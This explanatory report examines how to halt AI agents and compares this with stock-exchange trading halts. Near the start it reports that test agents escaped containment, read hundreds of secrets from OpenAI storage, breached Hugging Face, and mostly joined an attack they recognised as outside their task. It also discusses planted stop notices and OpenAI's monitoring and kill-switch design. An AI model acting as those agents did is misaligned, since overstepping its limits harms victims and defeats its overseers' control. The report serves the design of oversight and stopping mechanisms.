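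Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, DW reported. OpenAI also changed its own rules for stopping agents. Automated monitors now examine a model's written reasoning and its actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

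Staff now need proof that an alert is false before they let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed proof of danger before they stopped one. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping the tests. If the alert had paged them at once under the new rule, a pause would have been due at 12:33, before agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage at 14:43.

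OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the monitors knowing what had happened in July, so the replay is a favourable test. A new case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

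The rule is easier to apply inside one company than between two. OpenAI bears the losses from its own false alarms. If firms A and B adopted the same rule for their trade, firm B could halt the trade by raising a doubt that firm A could not disprove within half an hour, and firm A would lose the sales. The firms would need an outsider to judge the alert, or they would need to require a payment from whichever side stopped the trade without good cause.

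For the stop itself, OpenAI built a central system, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the process:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the system that runs the model.
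3. The engine checks whether the job still has permission. If a person or an automated monitor has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request.

A model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains that this delay occurs because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of looking up each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In practice, people account for most of the response time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and they then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the 35 seconds are about 1 per cent of the total.

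A central register also addresses the problem OpenAI had in late July, when it was still finding versions of the model to shut down. Control Room doesn't depend on each research program obeying an order to quit. The program can keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it gets no more output from the model. Like any halt at the servers running the model, this doesn't cancel commands already issued or recover stolen data.

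If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests. That is a sensible default for research jobs, which can usually wait, but it would be riskier for an agent halfway through a trade. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems, and the company has separate tools for taking down models that serve customers. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

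Hugging Face still couldn't use Control Room directly, because an outsider doesn't know the job number and has no authority to order a stop. It would have to persuade someone at OpenAI to act, which again requires knowing that the agents are OpenAI's.

### Stopping an agent with a message

An outsider might try to stop the agents without going through their owner. Agents read files, web pages and error messages as they work, so a victim could place a notice in its own systems telling them to stop. The July message board offers indirect evidence on whether agents would comply, because the agents there received many instructions from other agents that had no formal authority over them.

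The agents developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often followed them. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to another agent. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file only when none came. Agents acting as recruiters also persuaded others to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing the test. Of the agents that agreed, several crashed or ended their own runs.

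But these messages appealed to the agents' shared goal of beating the scorer. With a stop notice, Hugging Face would have been asking them to give up a route to that goal. Under the test's own instructions, agents were to use only one specified flaw, but many worked hard to get round that restriction. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, although agents' reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task. Even the agents' own conventions sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal and then proceeded. A stop notice might have turned some agents away, but Hugging Face could not have relied on it.

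A notice that worked reliably could be abused in the same way as a forged stop order. Another manufacturer that wanted the same scarce parts as firm B could plant such a notice where firm B's buying agent would read it, then buy the parts while the agent was idle.

The agents on the message board had a version of this problem. On 13 July, one reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign their messages digitally so that readers could check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. A signature can expose a forged order, but it doesn't show that the sender has the right to give one. OpenAI's agents would have had no reason to obey a signed order from Hugging Face unless OpenAI had told them to accept it.

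OpenAI intends to train its agents to resist manipulation through channels they cannot verify, which makes an unsigned notice less likely to work. The training should make the agents harder to hijack, but it may also lead them to ignore a genuine request from a victim. An outsider's stop signal would be both effective and hard to abuse only if owners agreed beforehand whose signals their agents accept and on what grounds. Victims would still need a way to reach the owner, since an agent that has already broken its owner's rules may ignore the signal too.

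## Stopping agents in a shared marketplace: delegation records and expiring permissions

Hugging Face did not know who owned the agents it faced and had no agreement with the owner about stopping them. A marketplace can avoid both problems by admitting only agents whose owners identify themselves and accept its stop orders. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose such a market. They worry that a group of agents may be able to do things that no member can do alone, and that testing agents one at a time would miss this danger. They would therefore build safeguards into the market as well as into the agents.

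The market would be partly sealed off from the internet and ordinary financial systems. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identity traceable to a legally identified owner.

### Keeping track of delegated work

Under the proposal, authorised overseers could stop a single action or a whole agent. Some overseers might be automated, because people may react too slowly. The market would also have to track every task an agent has started or delegated within it.

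For firm B, this record would list the searching and paying sub-agents under the buying agent, so an overseer who stopped the buying agent would know to stop them too. Each agent would also run in its own sandbox, an isolated software environment that lets actions reach the market only after they pass local safety checks. An overseer could then close off one faulty agent and leave the rest of the market open. Tomašev and colleagues concede that strict containment of individual agents may not be fully achievable.

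Agents can also act outside the marketplace's record. Reid and colleagues describe trading partners inducing agents to follow a link or move a conversation to an outside channel. If firm A's freight sub-agent books a lorry through a haulier's own website, the market's record doesn't cover what happens from there on.

Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to resume work if a review finds that the stop was unwarranted. Firm A would be less reluctant to accept a halt if it expected the halt to be short. But restarting the trade would take more than switching the agents back on, because quoted prices may have expired during the pause and someone else may have bought the stock. The proposal is for a future network much larger than today's, and it mostly lists requirements rather than finished mechanisms.

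### What each party can halt or cancel

Reid and colleagues divide their controls among the firm that deploys an agent, the agreement that binds the firms, and the infrastructure the firms share. The table shows the controls that stop agents or undo what they have done.

| Where the control sits | Halting | Cancelling or rolling back |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | Shutting down sub-agents with their main agent; time limits on agents; caps on their number and spending; staff with authority to pause work or revoke access to tools | Returning agents to a saved earlier state; withdrawing actions that have not yet taken effect |
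| Agreement between firms | | Named arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for large deals |
| Shared infrastructure | Automatic limits that slow or pause activity; compulsory delays before agents' decisions reach the market | A clearance period before a transaction becomes final |

The empty cell means that none of the agreement-level controls gives firm A or firm B the right to stop the other's agents. The firms would have to add that right to their contract and specify the evidence that firm B must show.

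A main agent shuts down its sub-agents by sending a signal as it closes. If it crashes, it may never send the signal. With a time limit, a sub-agent that has lost its main agent still shuts itself down eventually.

Rolling back is riskier between two firms than inside one. Suppose firm B restores its buying agent to a state saved before the agent placed the 100,000 dollars of open orders. The selling agent still has those orders, but the restored buying agent has no record of them and may place them again. Reid and colleagues point out that once an action commits two organisations, neither can reverse it alone, so both firms would have to roll back to the same point or agree to cancel the orders.

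A clearance period avoids some of this trouble because the owners can intervene before a deal is final. But it delays every sound transaction, and firm A must either wait to ship or ship at its own risk.

### Letting affected people decide

Some agents affect many people who neither own them nor trade with them. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, give a mathematical rule by which such people could decide whether an agent keeps running. Each person has an allowance of a special currency and can spend it for or against the agent. The agent has no allowance. The rule measures each side's support by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum:

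S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each, for a score of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single objector contributes 36, for a score of 36. The supporters win, although they spent only 20 in total, because the rule favours many small contributions over one large one.

An agent needs a bigger lead to start than to continue, say 40 to start and 20 to continue. The lead of 64 in the example lets the agent start. A second objector then contributes 4, which raises the opposition to (6 + 2)² = 64 and cuts the lead to 36. The agent keeps running, although a lead of 36 would not have been enough to start it. When a third objector contributes another 4, the opposition reaches 100, the lead falls to zero and the agent halts. The gap between the two required leads keeps small changes in opinion from switching the agent on and off. The agent must also have a minimum amount of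 support and stay within certified safety limits, which no amount of support can override.

Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause with a review, because an instant kill switch would invite abuse and discourage owners from joining. The gate also operates only once per period, so if the period is a week, someone who finds a fault just after a renewal may wait almost a week for the next decision. Partly for this reason, the rule suits only reversible harm, and the paper excludes catastrophic risks.

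It also excludes rival trading agents, because they have no natural group of people entitled to vote. Firms A and B therefore couldn't use it for their parts trade, but a city might use it for an agent that allocates electricity. Even there, people could abuse the square roots. If the objector with 36 units secretly gave nine friends 4 units each to spend, the opposition would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. They also leave open how to stop the agent from manipulating the voters. The rule is so far a formal model of one agent, with proofs of some of its properties.

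### Telling when all the work has ended

After a halt, someone has to confirm that the agents have actually stopped. Computer scientists call this problem termination detection and have studied it for decades. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a job spread over several computers has ended when every computer is idle and no message is still in transit between them.

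The platform can't simply ask each agent in turn whether it is idle, because a message can restart an agent that has already answered. For example, the confirming sub-agent might truthfully report that it is idle, then start work again when a payment notice arrives.

A controller can tell when all work has stopped by attaching credit to tasks and messages. The controller starts with a credit of 1, which it divides among the first tasks. When an agent delegates a task or sends a message that could cause work, it attaches part of its credit, which the recipient adds to its own. An agent that goes idle returns all its credit to the controller. Because nobody creates or destroys credit, the controller can hold 1 again only when no agent is working and no message is in transit.

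The platform could be the controller in the trade between firms A and B. It gives half the credit to the selling agent and half to the buying agent. Each main agent keeps 1/4 of the total and gives 1/8 to each of its two sub-agents. The platform then orders a halt that lets agents finish what they are doing but bars them from starting new business.

| Event | Platform holds | Still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
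| The halt order goes out | 0 | Main agents 1/4 each; sub-agents 1/8 each |
| Both main agents and the confirming and searching sub-agents go idle | 3/4 | Freight 1/8; paying 1/8 |
| The paying sub-agent sends the confirming sub-agent a payment notice with 1/16 attached, then goes idle | 13/16 | Freight 1/8; notice 1/16 |
| The confirming sub-agent records the payment and goes idle again | 7/8 | Freight 1/8 |
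| The freight sub-agent finishes its last booking and goes idle | 1 | Nothing |

If the freight sub-agent had finished before the payment notice arrived, all six agents would have been idle at the same time, but the platform would have held only 15/16 and kept waiting.

This method suits rival firms because the platform needs to see only the credit that comes back, not either firm's instructions or messages. However, if the returned credit totals only 7/8, the platform can tell that some work is unfinished but not where. A record of delegated tasks would help it find the agent holding the missing 1/8.

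The method also adds traffic, since the number of credit messages grows in proportion to the number of ordinary messages. Long chains of delegation cut the credit into tiny fractions. After 54 halvings, the missing share is so small that 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can round the platform's total up to 1 while an agent is still working.

### When an agent crashes or its owner lies

If the freight sub-agent crashes while it holds 1/8 of the credit, the platform's total stays at 7/8. The platform would see the same total if the sub-agent were only slow. If the platform wrongly assumes a crash and writes off the missing credit, it announces that all work has ended, and the sub-agent then books another lorry.

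Fokkink and colleagues note that detecting termination despite crashes generally requires a perfect failure detector, which reports every crash and never reports a working computer as crashed. Engineers can build one if they know the longest time a message or a program can take and if the computers' clocks stay closely synchronized. Such a limit is hard to set for an agent that may be waiting for a person to answer an e-mail.

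Their own algorithm passes a token round a ring of computers. The token keeps a separate count of messages sent and received for each computer, so it can discard the counts of any that have crashed. The paper proves that the algorithm works, and a systematic check by software found a subtle bug in an already published version. An earlier experiment ran the algorithm on emulated networks of up to 144 computers. The algorithm assumes that a crashed computer never comes back, but many cloud services restart failed programs automatically. A freight sub-agent that restarted with its old task list would break that assumption.

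A timeout is simpler. *On Detecting Termination in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015) covers radios that change frequency to find free spectrum. Its credit scheme announces termination when all the credit has come back or when a time limit passes. The limit keeps the system from waiting forever. But an announcement after a timeout shows only that time has run out, so the platform should not treat it as proof that firm A has stopped shipping.

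Crashes are accidental, but firm A also has a motive to cheat, because it earns money from every order it ships. Its freight sub-agent could return its 1/8 share of the credit and keep booking lorries, and the platform would announce a complete stop. The firm could also start another sub-agent without giving it any credit. If the contract delayed firm B's refund until all work had ended, firm A could keep back a small share of the credit to delay the announcement.

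The platform can prevent some of this by registering and signing every division of credit, so that an agent can't return more than it received. But a signature can't prove that an agent is idle. Reid and colleagues make the same point about signed activity logs, which show that a participant vouched for a record, not that it is true. The credit method therefore works well among one firm's own agents, or between firms that trust each other's software. Against a dishonest firm, the platform needs a control that doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation.

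### Revoking permissions or letting them expire

The platform has such a control if agents can act only through services that check their permissions. A payment service can refuse the paying sub-agent whether or not the sub-agent is idle, but it must check permissions at the right time. Reid and colleagues give an example in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars and then corrects the limit to 10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The company updates its records correctly, but the agent checks its authority only at the start and nothing checks the records again before the purchase. The agent therefore closes a deal above the new limit.

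An authority can withdraw a permission by revoking it, which means telling every service that relies on the permission to stop accepting it. Alternatively, it can issue short-lived permissions and refuse to renew them. OpenAI's Control Room is a working example of revocation inside one company.

Revocation takes effect quickly once the message arrives, but the authority has to reach every service that might accept the permission. Reid and colleagues regard this as an open problem when no central provider stays in contact with all of these services. Expiry needs no message because the permission includes its own end date, but it suits long-running agents poorly, since they must keep renewing their permissions.

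### How long an agent can keep acting

To calculate the difference, suppose a message takes at most 2 seconds, the platform resends an unanswered revocation every 30 seconds, and the clocks of the platform and the payment service differ by at most 5 seconds. In the worst case for expiry, the paying sub-agent has renewed its permission just before the platform decides to stop it.

If *n* revocation messages are lost, the sub-agent can act for up to 2 + 30*n* seconds. With a permission that lasts *L* seconds, it can act for up to *L* + 5 seconds.

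| Method | All messages arrive | First two revocations lost | Payment service out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation alone | 2 seconds | 62 seconds | No limit |
| Ten-minute permissions alone | 10 minutes 5 seconds | 10 minutes 5 seconds | 10 minutes 5 seconds |
| One-minute permissions alone | 65 seconds | 65 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Revocation and ten-minute permissions | 2 seconds | 62 seconds | 10 minutes 5 seconds |

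The combination in the last row is best for most trades. Revocation works quickly in the ordinary case, and expiry limits how long a permission lasts when communication fails.

One-minute permissions would give a tighter limit, but a marketplace with 100,000 agents would need about 1,700 renewals a second, compared with about 170 for ten-minute permissions. If the renewal service failed for two minutes, every agent would lose its permission, some of them halfway through a trade. Agents with ten-minute permissions that renew after five minutes could keep their permissions through a failure of up to five minutes.

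Delegation can extend these limits. Suppose a main agent may give its sub-agent a new ten-minute permission at any time. If it did so just before its own permission ran out, the sub-agent could act until about 20 minutes after the decision to stop. With five levels of agents, the limit would be about 50 minutes. A rule that no sub-agent's permission may outlast that of the agent that started it prevents this.

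Software can also do a lot in ten minutes. If the paying sub-agent settled a 5,000-dollar invoice every 30 seconds, it could pay for all 100,000 dollars of open orders before a ten-minute permission expired. A spending cap of 20,000 dollars in any 24 hours would limit it to four of those invoices.

A clearance period longer than the time an agent can keep acting can close most of the remaining gap. If payments took 15 minutes to clear, none made after the decision to stop would be final when the permission expired at 10 minutes 5 seconds. Someone would then have almost five minutes to cancel the earliest payments, and longer for the rest. This would protect firm B's money, but any lorry firm A had already sent would still be on the road.

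### A freeze in working software

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source software kit that already combines several of these controls. An owner sets spending rules for an agent. A separate component holds the keys that sign the agent's payments, checks each payment against the rules, and sends any that fall outside them to the owner for approval. Each agent has a certificate with an expiry date. The kit allows up to five levels of sub-agents, but the owner must sign a certificate for each one. A sub-agent's spending counts against the budget of the agent above it, so an agent can't get round its limit by dividing a purchase among sub-agents.

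The owner can freeze an agent at any time, after which the component signs nothing more for it. The freeze doesn't recall payments the component has already signed and released, or money already in escrow. An agent could keep a signed payment and submit it after the freeze. The limits in the table therefore hold only if signed payments expire too, or if the payment service can cancel them.

The freeze also depends on keeping the agent from using the keys directly, because an agent that can do so can bypass both the rules and the freeze. Wang reports that the kit has 208 software tests, and sets targets of automatically blocking at least 90 per cent of unauthorised transactions and adding less than 200 milliseconds to a typical transaction. The paper specifies the experiments that would show whether the kit meets these targets.

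In Wang's design, each owner can freeze only its own agents. Firm B could use the kit to stop its buying agent and both sub-agents, but it would need the platform to act against firm A's. If the two firms' agents also dealt with each other on a second platform, the first platform's order would not apply there. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange halts across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered such a halt and a firm like A sought compensation for lost sales.

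## Trading halts on stock exchanges

Unlike the operators of agent marketplaces, American stock exchanges have had a joint arrangement for halting trading since 1988, even though they compete with each other, as do the firms whose programs trade on them. They rely mainly on circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when a price or an index crosses a published limit. An exchange can halt trading without showing that anyone's program is faulty or getting the traders' consent.

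### From one firm to the whole market

Brokers, the firms that send orders to exchanges for themselves and their customers, apply the first controls. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a market access rule. It says brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The rule also covers customers who trade through a broker's connection, so the broker is responsible for blocking bad orders from programs it did not write.

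A second set of rules, called limit up–limit down, pauses trading in a single security. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes them. Central data processors average the prices of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes and set a price band around that average. For a large company's stock priced above $3, the band is normally 5 per cent either way. If the average is $25, nobody may trade the stock below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy or withdraw the shares offered at that price. If they don't, trading in the stock stops on every exchange for five minutes.

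Prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times in 2025, but only 11 per cent of those cases led to a pause. There were 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day, up 22.5 per cent from 2024. Because the band moves with the price, it can miss large changes that happen gradually. A stock that fell steadily by a fifth over an hour would probably not trigger a pause, since its price would stay close to its five-minute average.

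The last set of rules halts the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls too far below its previous close. The table applies the limits in NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* to a previous close of 6,000.

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent (Level 1) | 5,580 | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
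| 13 per cent (Level 2) | 5,220 | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent (Level 3) | 4,800 | Markets close for the day | Markets close for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. If the index fell to 5,580, recovered after the halt and then fell to 5,580 again, trading would not halt again unless the index reached 5,220. The exchanges also recalculate the limits every day. If the index closed at 5,600, just short of a halt, the next day's first limit would be 5,208. The market could therefore lose 13 per cent over two days without a halt.

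On 9 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent within six minutes of the opening, and trading stopped for about 15 minutes. Texas Public Radio's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (2020) notes that this was the first market-wide halt since 27 October 1997. The first limit in 1997 was a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.54 per cent of its value. The SEC found little evidence that the market had needed a halt. A limit fixed in points becomes stricter as an index rises, so the exchanges now use percentages. An agent's fixed spending cap would likewise become too strict if its owner's business grew.

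### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices had already fallen more than 4 per cent when they dropped another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US regulators CFTC and SEC. Most of that second drop reversed within half an hour. The fall didn't reach the limits for halting trading across the market, which were wider then than they are today.

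*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the official account. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, which raised the volume without adding buyers who would hold the contracts. The higher volume made the program sell faster.

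By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1 per cent. Buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

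During such a pause, traders can submit new orders but the exchange doesn't execute any. This gives buyers time to respond before another sale pushes the price down further. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, followed by an organised reopening. The 2010 pause is some evidence that this helps, but prices might have recovered anyway. The market's recovery was also incomplete. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but there were still far fewer waiting orders than before.

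The pause covered only the futures contract, and many individual stocks kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The SEC approved a trial of pauses in single stocks the following month, and the limit up–limit down mechanism later replaced those pauses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

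On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because it could not stop its own program quickly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran the old code.

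The old program was supposed to divide a large order into smaller ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that kept count and never retested the rest, so the program kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

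Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

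A simple check comparing the orders entering the system with those leaving it could have caught the fault. The SEC found that Knight lacked such a check and had broken the market access rule. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under that rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

Price-based halts are a poor substitute for a firm's own controls. The SEC identified 37 stocks whose price moved more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. In many others, Knight accumulated unwanted shares without moving the price that far. A price limit on the platform would likewise miss firm B's unneeded orders. Firm B could catch them by comparing its buying agent's orders with the factory's production plan and blocking any that exceeded it.

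### More than a thousand halts in one morning

On 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in foreign markets, investors sent American exchanges a large number of orders to sell at whatever price they could get. The exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 times on a typical day, according to a study published by the New York Stock Exchange (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*). Most of the pauses came in the first hour of trading.

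InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of that day's trading halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products. These are mostly funds that hold assets, often stocks, and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund share costs 80 dollars and represents stocks worth 100, they buy the fund and sell the stocks. That morning, many of the stocks had not opened or were paused, so traders couldn't be sure what they were worth or sell them. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

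The missing stock prices were only part of the problem. One large fund held only stocks that had opened on time, yet far fewer of its shares than normal were on offer or wanted at the best prices. Wilson and colleagues found that the safety controls protecting individual firms had also driven away some buyers, leaving fewer for everyone else. Some trading systems treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut themselves down. Others reached the risk limits that the market access rule requires, and staff had to override the limits by hand.

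The price bands also slowed the recovery. At the time, they were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading. A fund priced at $50 could fall 10 per cent to $45 before 9:45 a.m. without a pause. After 9:45, the band narrowed to 5 per cent, so a fund with an average price of $45 would reach the upper limit at $47.25 as it recovered. More than 60 per cent of the day's pauses began when prices were rising. The exchanges have since dropped the wider opening bands.

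The market-wide breaker never triggered, although the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8 per cent. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) explains that the published index fell only 5.2 per cent because it used the previous Friday's prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE. By 9:35, the NYSE had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its stocks in the index. At live prices, the fund's holdings had lost 8 per cent, enough for a Level 1 halt. A trigger for agents could fail in the same way if it relied on the agents' own reports, which might stop arriving just when trouble began.

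### How trading restarts

Exchanges usually reopen a paused stock with an auction. They collect orders during the pause and then execute as many as possible at a single price. In a simplified example, sellers offer 300 shares at any price, 200 at 23 dollars or more and 300 at 24 dollars or more. Buyers want 400 shares at up to 25 dollars, 300 at up to 24 and 400 at up to 23.

| Possible price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted | Shares that would trade |
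|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | 500 | 1,100 | 500 |
| $24 | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| $25 | 800 | 400 | 400 |

The stock reopens at 24 dollars because that price allows the most shares to trade. The owners of the first 300 shares would have accepted any price, but they get 24 dollars too. In continuous trading, they would have received whatever the few remaining buyers were offering when their orders arrived.

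The auction that reopens trading after a pause works badly if too few buyers have arrived. On 24 August 2015, 79 securities listed on the NYSE Arca exchange were each paused at least five times. One trader told Wilson and colleagues that the market needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt", meaning one that lasts until there are enough orders to buy and sell. NYSE Arca decided to extend a halt automatically when buy and sell orders were far out of balance.

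Firms A and B would need a different procedure, because two companies with one disputed order list can't hold an auction. They could check each open order against firm B's production plan and restart with only the orders both firms confirm.

### China's four-day experiment and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day, the second within about seven minutes of the reopening. On 7 January, it reached both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

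China's two limits were close together. After an index close of 6,000, the halts would come at 5,700 and 5,580, which are 120 points apart. The first two American limits would be 360 points apart from the same close. A Chinese investor still holding shares after the first halt therefore had good reason to sell at once, before the second halt ended trading for the day.

As prices fall towards a limit known to trigger a halt, traders rush to sell before trading stops, which pushes prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose that a seller expects to lose $2 per share by being unable to trade during a halt. If the chance of a halt is 10 per cent, the seller should be willing to accept up to 20 cents less per share to sell now. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, that amount rises to $1.20. Each seller who accepts a lower price makes the halt more likely, which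 gives the next seller a stronger reason to do the same.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the effect can occur without panic or irrational traders. In their mathematical model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more stock. Nobody can trade during a halt, so borrowing is dangerous if the price might be much lower when trading resumes. The optimists therefore have to repay their loans by selling shares to the pessimists as the halt begins, and the price falls to what the pessimists will pay. Everyone can foresee this, so the circuit breaker makes prices lower and more volatile even before they reach the limit, which makes them more likely to reach it.

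The evidence from real markets is mixed. China's experience fits the theory, but investors there also faced bad economic news and a falling currency, and share prices kept falling after regulators dropped the rule. In the United States in 2015, some market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) told Wilson and colleagues that fear of a 7 per cent halt, which might have left them stuck with shares, was only one of many reasons they had held back. Even so, this suggests that a magnet effect could come from buyers withdrawing as well as from sellers hurrying.

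March 2020 was a better test, because the American market reached the 7 per cent limit on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied those days and reported in 2021 that it had found no significant magnet effect and that the halts had helped calm the market. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and four halts in one month are a small sample.

Earlier studies of single stocks suggest that the magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they near a limit, depends on what happens once the limit is reached. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found the effect in Taiwan as prices approached the upper daily limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. Traders have less reason to rush if they expect that they can trade again at a fair price within minutes.

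An agent marketplace that publishes its triggers could create the same incentive. If the platform halted trade between firms A and B once disputed orders reached 100,000 dollars, firm A's agent would have a reason to ship everything it could when the total reached 95,000. Keeping the limit secret would prevent this, but the firms might then suspect the platform of timing the halt to favour one of them. It would be safer to publish the limit, keep the halt short and guarantee payment for valid orders, so that the firms lose less from a halt.

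### Overnight trading in 2026

The main recent change to the American rules concerns trading hours, not AI. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026 and stay open 23 hours a day, five days a week. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The bands apply to every order, whether a person, a simple program or an AI model chose it.

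The overnight bands are much wider than the daytime bands, and they don't move during the night. For most stocks, the lower limit is 20 per cent below the official closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. The upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher of the two. If a stock closed at $50 and was trading at $48 by 7:45 p.m., traders could buy and sell it overnight at any price from $38.40 to $60.

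Reaching a limit at night doesn't trigger an automatic pause. The exchange that lists the company can halt the stock, but trading then can't resume until the night session ends. The SEC reasons that a later session is likely to have more buyers and sellers. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that overnight trading made up only about 0.9 per cent of share volume before the change. A five-minute pause at 2 a.m. might therefore end with very few people ready to trade.

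Agents can trade at any hour, but the people who review halts aren't always available. A marketplace could let agents work overnight within fixed limits and keep any halted trade on hold until staff from both firms are available to review it.

### What exchanges have that other agents lack

Exchange halts depend on several conditions that are rarely all met elsewhere. The table compares exchanges on these conditions with the trade between firms A and B and with agents that meet on the open internet.

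| Condition | American stock exchanges | Firms A and B's platform | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt covers every place to trade | 17 exchanges follow one plan | Covers only its own platform | No common plan |
| Someone answers for each participant | Orders arrive through regulated brokers | Possible if the platform checks owners | Owners may be unknown |
| Everyone can see a common measure | Prices of identical shares | Prices of parts, which may differ | Usually none |
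| Trading restarts by a set procedure | An auction at one price | The firms would have to agree on one | None |

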